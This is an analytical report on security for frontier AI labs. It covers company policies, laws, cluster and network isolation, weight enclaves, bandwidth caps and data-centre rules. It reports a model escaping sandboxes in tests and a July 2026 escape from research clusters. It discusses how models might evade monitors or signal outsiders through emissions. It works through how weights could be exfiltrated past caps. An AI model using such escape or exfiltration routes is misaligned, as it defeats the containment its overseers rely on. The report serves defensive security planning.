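The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched dangerous capabilities with required protections. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, says that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

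Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was meant to protect model weights against most attackers. In October 2024, the company published a non-binding list of planned controls (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would get temporary access to weights only after giving a reason, using a hardware login device and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would get tools that didn't need direct access to the weights, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders.

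Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that its weapons scenario required many people to have an unguarded model, that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This reasoning has the same gap as Google DeepMind's, since one employee who published the weights could give everybody an unguarded model. The change also puts ASL-3 below RAND's SL3 in one respect, because RAND expects an SL3 system to withstand insiders.

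Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the policy's whole structure. Anthropic gives two reasons. First, if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Second, listing the controls for future levels of capability had proved "overly rigid". The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still uses the name ASL-3 for Anthropic's current protections but does not list controls for ASL-4.

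Anthropic now promises to delay its work in two situations. Both require a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic must match them. Outside these situations, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing. A model that could help design new biological weapons but could not automate research would trigger neither promise.

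*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published with the announcement, predicted that some readers would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The legal change was therefore smaller than it looked, but the practical change was still large because the old text made a pause the default and required an explanation for any departure.

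Critics also object to measuring safety against competitors. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study published two months before the rewrite, that the practice could let standards weaken across the industry. Each company can point to another's weakness to excuse its own. Anthropic's argument is somewhat persuasive when a rival holds an equally dangerous model behind weaker defences, since a thief would target the rival instead. It is much less persuasive for the company with the best model. It also supports being slower to pause better than it supports weaker security, because a developer can often strengthen its defences while it continues to train.

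The new policy puts dated goals in a separate document, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company says may change. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for threats from human and AI insiders. By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. It added the physical security of data centres to this goal in October 2026.

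The Roadmap also records delays. Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of its research on extreme security by 15 May 2026, but moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on the broader improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the goal by building prototype environments and running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had not concentrated on matching physical security. Because the Roadmap is public, outsiders can see that the date moved and why, but Anthropic still sets and changes the goals and assesses its own progress.

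Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate top-tier research teams, or dramatically accelerate their work, as soon as early 2027. It advises the industry that a model at the corresponding threshold probably needs roughly SL4. The broadest security goal on its own Roadmap is not due until July, and according to the press accounts described earlier, its defences in late 2026 were at or just below SL3. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time it reaches the threshold, but it has not promised SL4 in any of its public goals.

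### OpenAI's Critical level and its first use

The main distinction in OpenAI's framework is between High and Critical capability. The company cannot release a model rated High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. Safeguards during development suit a model that can attack other systems from inside a test, because withholding the model from customers would not prevent such an attack.

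The framework leaves the judgment to OpenAI itself. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership may accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision also left open the possibility of releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

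The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. A team planning a cluster could learn from the framework that it would need stronger safeguards, but not which ones to buy or build.

OpenAI announced security controls for Astra on 7 August 2026, after it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. The controls included isolated testing environments, restricted network and tool access, sandboxed code execution, and encryption and other added protection for the model's weights. Monitors would read the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and could interrupt dangerous activity. OpenAI also committed to recommending controls to outside organisations that run high-risk tests for it.

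The evidence for the final designation included expert observations as well as benchmark scores. According to OpenAI, experts watched Astra find previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and link them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. These results matter for containment because training and evaluation clusters also rely on sandboxes and operating systems to confine the model.

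OpenAI said safeguards at this level must protect against malicious people using the model and against the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. It said the second requirement applies to internal development. When it confirmed Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September, it judged the safeguards good enough for release.

The rule clearly had some effect, since a company under heavy commercial pressure stopped part of its most valuable work. Yet OpenAI drew up the detailed controls only after the model had shown signs of needing them, and the conclusion that they were sufficient is OpenAI's own. The company seems to have recognised that its framework was out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching the critical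 thresholds.

### Duties to protect and duties to publish

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act directly requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones) to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets out more specific measures for meeting this requirement. Signing the Code is voluntary, but as Stelling and colleagues explain, a company can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

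Under the Code, each signatory must state a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. METR, whose template draws mainly on this chapter, lists protections for unreleased models that include encryption of the weights, limits on unmonitored access by staff and other measures against insider threats. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download. The exemption depends only on this comparison, not on the tools a researcher might give the model.

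These duties apply to the development environment. METR quotes European Commission guidelines under which a model's lifecycle begins when its large pretraining run starts, and the company must assess and reduce risks continuously from then on. But the Code does not require a particular RAND level, and the signatory chooses which other attackers to include in its security goal.

California's SB 53 mainly requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. Among other things, the framework must describe the practices that secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, and how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The Act sets no minimum level of security. A company would apparently comply if it described modest defences and maintained them, but could face a penalty if it promised SL4 and reached only SL3.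 Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and add that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less, or to promise more vaguely. It may also lead them to separate their ambitions from their legal commitments. Anthropic already states that it handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, so a California court would probably not enforce the goals in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Companies probably feel more pressure from having to describe their practices in public, because employees, customers and rivals can compare the description with what they know.

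Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. GovAI counts both laws and the EU AI Act among those that company frameworks helped to shape. Companies created these frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers in both states then made them binding, whatever level of security they set.

The US government's 2026 executive measures impose neither kind of duty on a private cluster, judging by Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work. An executive order sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share models with the government before release. It also directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a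 classified test of their cyber capabilities.

A companion memorandum, NSPM-11, is more directly relevant to securing training and evaluation environments. It instructs the NSA to form partnerships with companies, which may decline. The partnerships could include hardening data centres, helping to vet staff and running joint exercises in which friendly hackers attack the company's systems. This could considerably help private companies defend against foreign intelligence services, whose methods they know little about.

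### Can anyone check the promises?

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave each framework a score on each criterion, with a quotation from the framework and an explanation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

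The study counts containment, meaning information security to stop a model from being stolen or escaping, as part of "risk treatment". The median score for that category was 21%, and the best practices combined would have reached 54%. The category also includes safeguards on released models and other measures, so these scores are only a rough guide to how well companies described the protection of their environments.

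The scores have other limitations. They measure companies' written policies rather than their practices, so a company with excellent but unpublished security could score badly. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper whose lead author also worked on the study, and developers might reasonably dispute how well nuclear power practices suit such a young field. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also replaced their policies since the study, so Anthropic's 34% applies to its old one.

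The complaint about vague language does not depend on the scores, and the current frameworks strongly support it. Meta's duty is limited to what is "commercially practicable", so an outsider could not establish a breach without knowing what Meta considered too expensive. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" has no measurable endpoint. Google DeepMind's levels look easier to check, but a clause lets the company accept a lower level that it judges adequate.

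The companies have serious reasons to want flexibility. Anthropic's first policy required new evaluations every three months, and the company later found that this led staff to test often when they should have been improving the tests. When it reviewed its compliance in 2024, one of the breaches it found was a round of evaluations finished three days late. Precise rules made this breach easy to detect, but it was trivial. Google DeepMind says it cannot always anticipate which protections will suit models beyond the current frontier, and that the specific measures may depend on the threats at the time. Both arguments apply especially to security controls, because attackers study them and find ways around them. Anthropic also withholds details from its public Roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

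These are good reasons not to publish a fixed list of controls, but weaker reasons for leaving open which attacker the defences must stop or what happens if they fall short. A company can keep a goal such as "able to stop a criminal syndicate and a malicious employee" for years, even if the firewalls and login systems used to meet it change every month. It can also keep the details secret, because an auditor can inspect them in confidence and report publicly whether the defences meet the goal. The study's criticism of the escape clauses is therefore stronger than its criticism of the missing technical detail.

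A laboratory writing rules for its own tiers can use the same division. For each tier, the rules can state which attacker the protection must stop, when it must be working and which activity halts if it isn't. The list of controls can go in a separate internal document that the security team updates as attacks change. An exception would need a named approver and an expiry date, so that protections accepted as "adequate for now" don't become permanent. The approver should also have to record what the exception would expose if the rating is right, since the pressure to grant exceptions will be greatest for the most capable model.

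## Separating networks and compute clusters

Once a laboratory knows which attacker each tier must stop, it has to decide how strictly to separate the tiers' machines. The options range from the cheapest, running every project on one cluster under different accounts, to the most expensive, giving a project a network with no connection to the outside world. Separate clusters and separate networks lie in between.

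### From a shared cluster to an air gap

On a shared cluster, the scheduler sorts projects into namespaces, which are named partitions with their own permissions. A researcher's account can start jobs and read files only in namespaces where it has permission. This stops a colleague from accidentally deleting another project's checkpoint, or a thief with one project's password from opening another project's storage. Researchers barely notice the restriction, and idle chips go to the next project in the queue.

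However, a namespace is only a set of software rules, and the projects it separates share a lot of equipment. Jobs from different namespaces may run on the same machine in containers, which package a program with its files but rely on the machine's operating system. A flaw in that operating system can let one job take over the machine and everything else running on it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found and combined flaws of this kind, so a namespace is a poor barrier against such a model. Kubernetes also lets jobs in different namespaces contact each other over the network unless a rule blocks it, and one administrator's account often has access to every namespace.

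If each project has its own machines within the cluster, projects no longer share an operating system. This also blocks attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown, in which one program works out another's data from side effects in the processor they share. RAND notes that researchers have repeatedly found similar flaws, although it is uncertain how often attackers have used them. Even with separate machines, the projects still share a scheduler, and whoever controls it can start a job on any machine.

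A separate cluster has its own scheduler, machines and storage. An attacker who takes over the cluster for small experiments gains no access to the flagship project's cluster if the two share no administrator accounts, login service or build system. This is hard to achieve because companies usually run one login service, and the same engineers often maintain both clusters from the same laptops. The main drawback for researchers is reduced flexibility. A laboratory that splits 10,000 chips into clusters of 7,000 and 3,000 can no longer run a job that needs 8,000, and idle chips in one cluster can't shorten the queue in the other.

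If two clusters share a company network, an attacker can use one to attack the other. Putting them on separate networks removes every route between them except through a gateway that checks the traffic. Logical separation uses the same switches for both networks and relies on settings to keep their traffic apart. Physical separation gives each network its own switches and cables, which costs more but prevents a wrong setting from connecting them. Either way, an intruder in the office network can't reach the cluster directly, and malware on the cluster can't contact its maker for instructions.

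Attackers therefore concentrate on the gateway and the connections it permits. Staff often enter a private network through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection over the internet. RAND reports that attackers exploit many VPN flaws within days of the vendor releasing a fix. They can also buy a zero-day, a flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about, for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Attackers can also get in through a supplier's connection. In the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, one of RAND's examples, they started from a heating and air-conditioning contractor's access. An attacker already inside can send data out through permitted connections, for example by uploading files to a public file-sharing site that the cluster is allowed to contact. The drawback of separation for researchers is that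 they must request each new destination, so they can't simply download a software package when they need it.

An air gap removes the gateway to the outside, so a stolen password is useless to somebody on another continent, and a program that breaks out of its sandbox cannot reach the internet. But people, equipment and storage devices still go in and out. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached computers that had no internet connection. RAND cites one press account that it got in through an insider recruited by Dutch intelligence, and another that it got in through hacked suppliers. RAND also cites a review by the security company ESET of 15 years of state efforts to cross air gaps.

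An air gap probably protects weights better than it protects machinery from sabotage, because a thief has to get in and then get a very large file out, whereas Stuxnet only had to get in. An air gap is also the hardest kind of separation to work with. Somebody has to carry in every package, data set and software patch, and an engineer can't restart a failed training run from home.

The invented laboratory uses namespaces for Tier 1, a separate cluster for Tier 2, a physically separate network for Tier 3 and an air gap for Tier 4. The researchers with the small public model no longer share a scheduler with the flagship, so they don't have to use one built to Tier 4 standards. Within Tier 4, the flagship and the cyber-capable model get separate networks, because the hacking exercises are the most likely source of an escape and the flagship's weights are among the worst things an escaped program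 could find.

### OpenAI's research clusters in 2024 and 2026

In June 2024, OpenAI described a design that combined a tightly managed Kubernetes cluster with strict limits on outgoing traffic. Researchers logged in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which looked for unusual logins and could apply extra checks to risky sessions. A VPN then connected them to the research environment.

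When a researcher submitted a job, Kubernetes used role-based access rules, which attach permissions to a person's function, to determine what the researcher and the job could do. It also used an admission controller, which inspects each job before it starts, to limit the job's privileges on the machine and its access to the network.

OpenAI kept its list of approved outside destinations short by using private links, which carry traffic to a cloud service without crossing the public internet. Model weights were also stored behind private links, and the storage required its own authorisation, so a job that could contact it couldn't necessarily read it. For some riskier tasks, the company added gVisor, a layer that separates a container from the machine's operating system.

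This was a sensible design against outsiders with stolen passwords and against careless staff. It was weaker against an attacker already running code on the cluster, because a list of destinations controls where data goes but not what it contains. OpenAI hired a security consultancy to attack the environment but did not report the results, and it withheld details of how it detected intruders. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge how strong the whole system was.

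After the escape in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research clusters in jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It prioritized safety and alignment work when moving workloads to the new environments.

The requirements that the company published in August include a principle missing from its 2024 account: a break-in at one workload or supporting service must not be enough to give unauthorised access to the internet or to another internal network. Suppose that jobs on a closed network get their software from a server that downloads it from the internet. Anyone who takes over that server can reach the internet, however strict the rules for the jobs are. A laboratory could fix this by using one server to download and check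 packages and another to supply them to jobs, with a link between them that carries only approved files.

OpenAI also removed shared services that it thought might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds even when it isn't using them. It required stronger isolation for code written by models and for any software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. The company is developing automated tests in which its models simulate attacks on the boundaries.

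The rule about single break-ins is a minimum, similar to the two independent layers that RAND includes in SL3. Two layers help only if they fail for different reasons. If an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each layer and the chances are independent, the chance of breaking both is 0.25%. If both layers run the same faulty software, the chance of breaking both is still 5%. Even two different layers may not stop a well-equipped attacker. RAND explains that defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days is very different from defending against one with two, because the attacker with 50 can get through several software barriers. A model that can find and combine its own zero-days poses a similar threat, so OpenAI's rule alone would be too weak for Astra.

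### The SL5 draft's enclaves

According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the best current practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5. Without a change of course, the group expects AI research to reach the threshold for automation before developers reach SL5. Version 0.1 of its draft standard, dated March 2026, sets out measures that developers must begin years ahead to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, although Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

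The design has two parts, one inside the other. The outer part is an air-gapped network for developing, training and using the most sensitive models inside the company. It can include several data centres and offices, as long as each site meets the draft's strict building rules. Encrypted links join the sites, and each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. These links may run through cables outsiders could reach, so the network's isolation depends on the encryption as well as on having no internet connection.

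This network contains the weight enclaves, isolated subnetworks that hold the protected weights and only the systems that need direct access to them. Training, fine-tuning, interpretability research and inference (running a model to get answers) take place in an enclave. Other work, including work on less dangerous models, stays in the outer network. Each enclave occupies a single site, and Thiergart and colleagues do not allow direct network connections between enclaves.

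Under the draft's rules, an enclave can run only programs that the company has specifically approved. A researcher who wants to change the training code writes the change in the outer network. The new code can run in the enclave only after the company has tested it and added a digital signature, which lets a machine confirm where the code came from and that nobody has altered it since. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclave, so nobody can experiment by typing commands where the weights are kept.

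Automated research needs a different arrangement, because a model that designs experiments writes far more code than people can review. The model runs in the enclave and sends its experiment out as text. The experiment runs in the outer network, on a confined machine with few privileges, and the results go back to the model. Unreviewed code therefore never runs beside the weights. If an experiment escapes its sandbox, it enters an air-gapped network instead of the internet, though it may still reach unpublished methods and other projects' machines there.

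This separation would be a considerable improvement on an ordinary research cluster, where unreviewed code and valuable weights often share machines. But its protection depends on the quality of the review, because a signature proves only that the company approved a program, which may still be harmful. Thiergart and colleagues also warn of "composition attacks", in which an attacker extracts data by combining operations that are each permitted.

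Interpretability researchers would lose the most. They often look at one result before deciding what to measure next, and under the draft each new piece of code would need testing and a signature. An approved tool could help by letting them choose the layer and the input text without writing new code. More flexible tools are riskier, because a tool that can perform any calculation on the weights amounts to the interactive environment the draft bans.

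A further difficulty is that a small model may begin training in the outer network and unexpectedly cross the capability threshold for protection. By then its checkpoints are on machines outside any enclave, and the laboratory has to find and move all of them. Separating networks therefore also requires the forecasts and early capability tests used to rate projects.

### What a bandwidth cap achieves

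An enclave still has to send out answers, measurements and experiment plans. Thiergart and colleagues would limit the rate of this outgoing traffic with hardware, so that an attacker who takes over the enclave's software can't raise the limit. The idea relies on weights being much larger than the outputs that people need. The minimum time for a theft is:

time = size in bits ÷ rate in bits per second

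A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second can transfer it out in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At one megabit (one million bits) per second, the same transfer takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. These rates are only illustrations, because the draft doesn't specify one.

The slower connection can still carry a lot of text. If a model's vocabulary contains about 131,000 tokens, 17 bits are enough to identify each one (2¹⁷ = 131,072). A connection of one megabit per second can therefore carry roughly 59,000 tokens, or about 44,000 words, every second.

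| Outbound limit | Time to copy the one-trillion-parameter model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 588 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 5.9 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 588,000 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 59,000 |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 5,900 |

The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about rate limits. Some called them extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm that work. How much the limits hinder work seems to depend largely on the kind of work. If each copy of a model writes 50 tokens a second, a one-megabit-per-second connection can serve nearly 1,200 copies at once, which is plenty for a team of human researchers.

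The same connection would be almost useless to an interpretability researcher. If one layer of the model produces 10,000 activations per token, at two bytes each, that is 160,000 bits per token, so the connection could carry that layer's activations for only about six tokens a second. The researcher has to run the analysis inside the enclave and send out only the conclusions.

Automated research could also need more bandwidth than the cap allows. A company running 100,000 copies of its model at 50 tokens a second would need 85 megabits per second for their output, enough for a thief to copy the weights in about 26 hours. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's private reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. If nine-tenths of the tokens are reasoning, this would reduce the required bandwidth to 8.5 megabits per second and lengthen the theft to about 11 days. The enclave's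 model could also send out only a broad plan, and a less capable model in the outer network could write the detailed code. If the required outputs are still too large, the draft calls for alternative controls.

The 93 days assume that the thief wants the whole file in its original form and has only one way out. Thieves can do better:

| What the thief copies | Size in bits | Exits at 1 Mbit/s each | Time |
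|---|---|---|---|
| Full model at one byte per parameter | 8 trillion | 1 | 93 days |
| Same model compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 4 trillion | 1 | 46 days |
| 100-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 400 billion | 1 | 4.6 days |
| Full model at one byte per parameter | 8 trillion | 10 | 9.3 days |
| 100-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 400 billion | 10 | 11 hours |

Compression makes a model somewhat less accurate, but a thief may accept that. Somebody who already has an earlier version may need to copy even less. If fine-tuning added or changed only 10 billion parameters, at one byte each, the update takes 22 hours to copy. A smaller model distilled from the flagship also takes less time to copy. The laboratory therefore has to base the bandwidth limit on the smallest valuable file in the enclave. To make copying take a year, the limit would be about 254 kilobits per second for the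 full trillion-parameter model, enough for 15,000 tokens per second, and less than 13 kilobits per second for the compressed 100-billion-parameter model, or about 750 tokens per second.

Laboratories can easily overlook extra exits, such as backup connections, the separate network that engineers use to restart machines, and any second enclave that holds the same weights. A thief can take a different part of the weights through each exit and reassemble them later, so the laboratory has to limit the total data leaving through all exits combined.

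A thief also has to share the connection with legitimate users. Someone who uses a tenth of a one-megabit connection to avoid attention needs about two and a half years to copy the full model, which may have lost much of its value by then. Someone who uses the whole connection for 93 days should be easy to notice. Thiergart and colleagues therefore combine the bandwidth cap with records of how much data leaves and searches for data hidden in ordinary traffic. If those searches fail, the cap still limits the loss.

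A bandwidth cap is a strong defence against the theft of large model weights, but it does little to protect anything small. At one megabit per second, a one-megabyte document describing a secret training method can be copied out in eight seconds, and a password in a fraction of a millisecond. Attack code is small too, so a cap would hardly slow a model that was trying to break into another system. The same connection can carry about five billion tokens a day, so a thief could also collect the model's answers and use them for distillation. Theft of small files, attacks on other systems and distillation therefore need their own controls.

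### Training across several sites

The most serious objection to the enclave design is that it may prevent a company from training one model at several sites. A single site may not have enough electricity or space for the largest runs.

In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips process different batches of data, calculate how each parameter should change, and combine their results before the next step. For the trillion-parameter model, one full set of changes at one byte per parameter is 8 trillion bits, as large as the weights themselves. Sending it out of an enclave once at one megabit per second would take 93 days. A run that needs an exchange every few seconds would require a connection of around a terabit (one trillion bits) per second. A cap high enough to allow this would also let a thief copy the whole model out in eight seconds.

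Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that distributed training "may prove infeasible" under their rules and list the problem as an open question. They are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in series, and ask for evidence, which they say may change the requirements. If the connections can't be made safe, they want ideas for training that exchanges data on encrypted physical media. Their one speculative example is reinforcement learning with a daily exchange.

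Delay would be a much harder obstacle to a daily exchange than the amount of data, since 8 trillion bits is one terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive. If a training step takes ten seconds, each site completes 8,640 steps between daily deliveries, and the copies of the model diverge. Methods that need fewer exchanges would help, but a daily exchange is far less frequent than combining results at every step.

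Reinforcement learning is a better candidate because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks. Each site could generate attempts with its own copy of the model and return mostly text, which is a small amount of data. Those copies would be at least a day out of date, and the training method would have to tolerate that. Every additional site would also need an enclave with a full copy of the weights, so the company would have more places to defend.

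If the evidence showed that long-distance encryption was good enough, the draft could allow a fast connection between two enclaves and keep the cap on every route out of the pair. The two sites would then work as one large enclave. An attacker who tapped the cable would get only encrypted data, but could store it in the hope of decrypting it years later. A break-in at either site would expose both. A failed encryption device could also interrupt training, because the safe response is to block all traffic. The draft leaves open how to provide spares without weakening that protection.

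The objection is therefore strong for the largest pretraining runs and weaker for reinforcement learning. It hardly affects evaluation or interpretability research, which can usually stay at one site. A company whose biggest runs already span several sites would have to accept smaller runs, build a larger site, or keep those runs outside the SL5 design until somebody solves the problem. The invented laboratory has to choose before it starts pretraining its flagship model, because a run split across two sites can't move into a single enclave unless one site can hold all of it.

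## Securing buildings, racks and chips

An air gap doesn't stop a technician from opening a server and taking a drive. Each tier therefore needs rules for its building, racks and chips as well as its network. An AI company may own none of the buildings or hardware it uses. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's research systems ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

### Duties in a rented data centre

In a common arrangement, the AI company rents servers from a cloud provider, which rents space from a building operator. The three typically divide the security work roughly like this:

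| Area | Building operator | Cloud provider | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Guards, doors and cameras | Decides which of its technicians may enter | Sets conditions in the contract and reviews entry records |
| Servers | Power, cooling and fire protection | Repairs, firmware and the software that divides machines among customers | Its own programs, accounts and settings |
| Data | Checks what people carry out | Wipes or destroys failed drives | Encrypts the data and holds the keys |
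| Incidents | Reports a forced door | Reports strange behaviour by a server | Decides whether to stop jobs or withdraw keys |

The companies can miss an attack even if each does its part. Suppose a contractor enters the hall to fix a cooling pump and a server restarts ten minutes later. The building operator has a record of the visit, the cloud provider has a record of the restart, and only the AI company knows that the server held a checkpoint. The contract should say who puts these facts together and how quickly the others must hand over their records.

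The AI company also has to trust the provider's staff. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that an ordinary server holds the weights unencrypted in memory while the model runs. People who control the host software or have physical access to the machine may be able to read them. *AI Security Priorities* raises the commercial concern that a provider running an AI company's model can learn the company's methods for operating large models at scale.

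OpenAI proposed remedies for both problems before it released GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, the company wanted isolation strong enough that a flaw in the provider's systems could not compromise an AI workload. For the building, it wanted strict entry controls, round-the-clock monitoring, a ban on storage media and rules for destroying data. A customer can write most of these building measures into a contract, but the isolation depends on the provider's hardware.

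The invented laboratory adds protection tier by tier:

| Tier | Building | Racks | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commercial hall shared with other customers | Shared | Standard settings |
| 2 | The same, with entry records open to the laboratory | Locked cabinets; the provider destroys failed drives on site | Encrypted storage; signed start-up software |
| 3 | A separate room that only approved technicians may enter | Cameras, and seals that show whether anyone has opened a server | Confidential computing, which protects data while a processor works on it |
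| 4 | A room built to the American standard for secret intelligence | Metal enclosures that block radio signals | Chips that protect the weights from their own host machine, once suppliers offer them |

The division of duties between the provider and the laboratory also changes by tier. In Tiers 1 and 2, the provider does most of the physical work and the laboratory checks its records. In Tier 3, a laboratory employee is present for every repair. In Tier 4, the laboratory takes over the whole space and decides who enters, even if another company still supplies the electricity.

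### Rooms built for secret intelligence

Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, which took effect in 2010, is the American standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft applies parts of it to model weights and other protected secrets instead of classified documents.

The draft divides buildings into red zones, where people and machines may handle protected information, and black zones, which have no network path to it. One building can contain both. Zoning depends on network access, so a desk in San Francisco belongs in a red zone if its computer can reach the SL5 network. A company that wants its researchers to stay in the city therefore has to build secure rooms there as well as at the data centre.

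The walls, floor and ceiling of a red zone form a continuous barrier that muffles sound. The room has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and any windows must be shielded and stay shut. Builders must also protect every point where a duct, pipe or power line passes through the barrier.

People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect anyone slipping in behind an authorised person. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and anybody without the highest staff clearance needs an escort. Wireless devices, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are banned, so researchers inside can't take calls or look things up on a phone.

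Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is left out in the room, or within 15 minutes if staff lock it in approved containers before they leave. A running server can't be locked in a safe, so the 5-minute limit would probably apply to an AI data hall. This restricts the choice of site, because guards have to be nearby at all hours.

Working electronics give off faint radio signals and disturb their power supply, and a nearby attacker can sometimes use these effects to work out what a machine is processing. The government calls this problem and its countermeasures TEMPEST. Red zones need radio shielding and dedicated equipment to smooth the power supply. Inside a weight enclave, the machines that process protected models also need shielded racks, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original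 power. The racks are also needed, according to Thiergart and colleagues, because an advanced model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to communicate with somebody outside.

Cables carrying enclave traffic out of the red zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even when the traffic is encrypted. The usual government rule requires this only for unencrypted traffic.

A company may not need to meet all of ICD 705. Thiergart and colleagues say which requirements it needs depends on whether it is defending only against the theft of weights and keys, or also against sabotage, the theft of research methods and a model acting on its own. Soundproofing, for instance, probably matters more in an office where researchers discuss unpublished methods than in a data hall full of noisy server fans.

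The draft also lets the company's own security chief certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. This seems to me a weak safeguard for the most dangerous models, since the certifier works for the company that would lose money if the building failed certification.

### Experience at the scale of an AI data centre

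Sella Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work on weight security, is arguing for a government programme, but the public record gives little reason to doubt this claim. Intelligence agencies have long experience with ICD 705 rooms, and commercial data centres already use guards and restricted entry, but neither shows that the full combination of protections works in a hall with tens of thousands of hot, frequently repaired chips. Anthropic's 2026 prototypes did not concentrate on physical security, so they don't provide that evidence either.

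Supervising repairs takes much more work at a site with 10,000 chips than in an intelligence office with a few dozen computers. If each chip needs attention once every three years, technicians make about nine visits a day. Under the draft's rules, every technician without the top clearance needs an escort, and somebody has to log everything the technician does.

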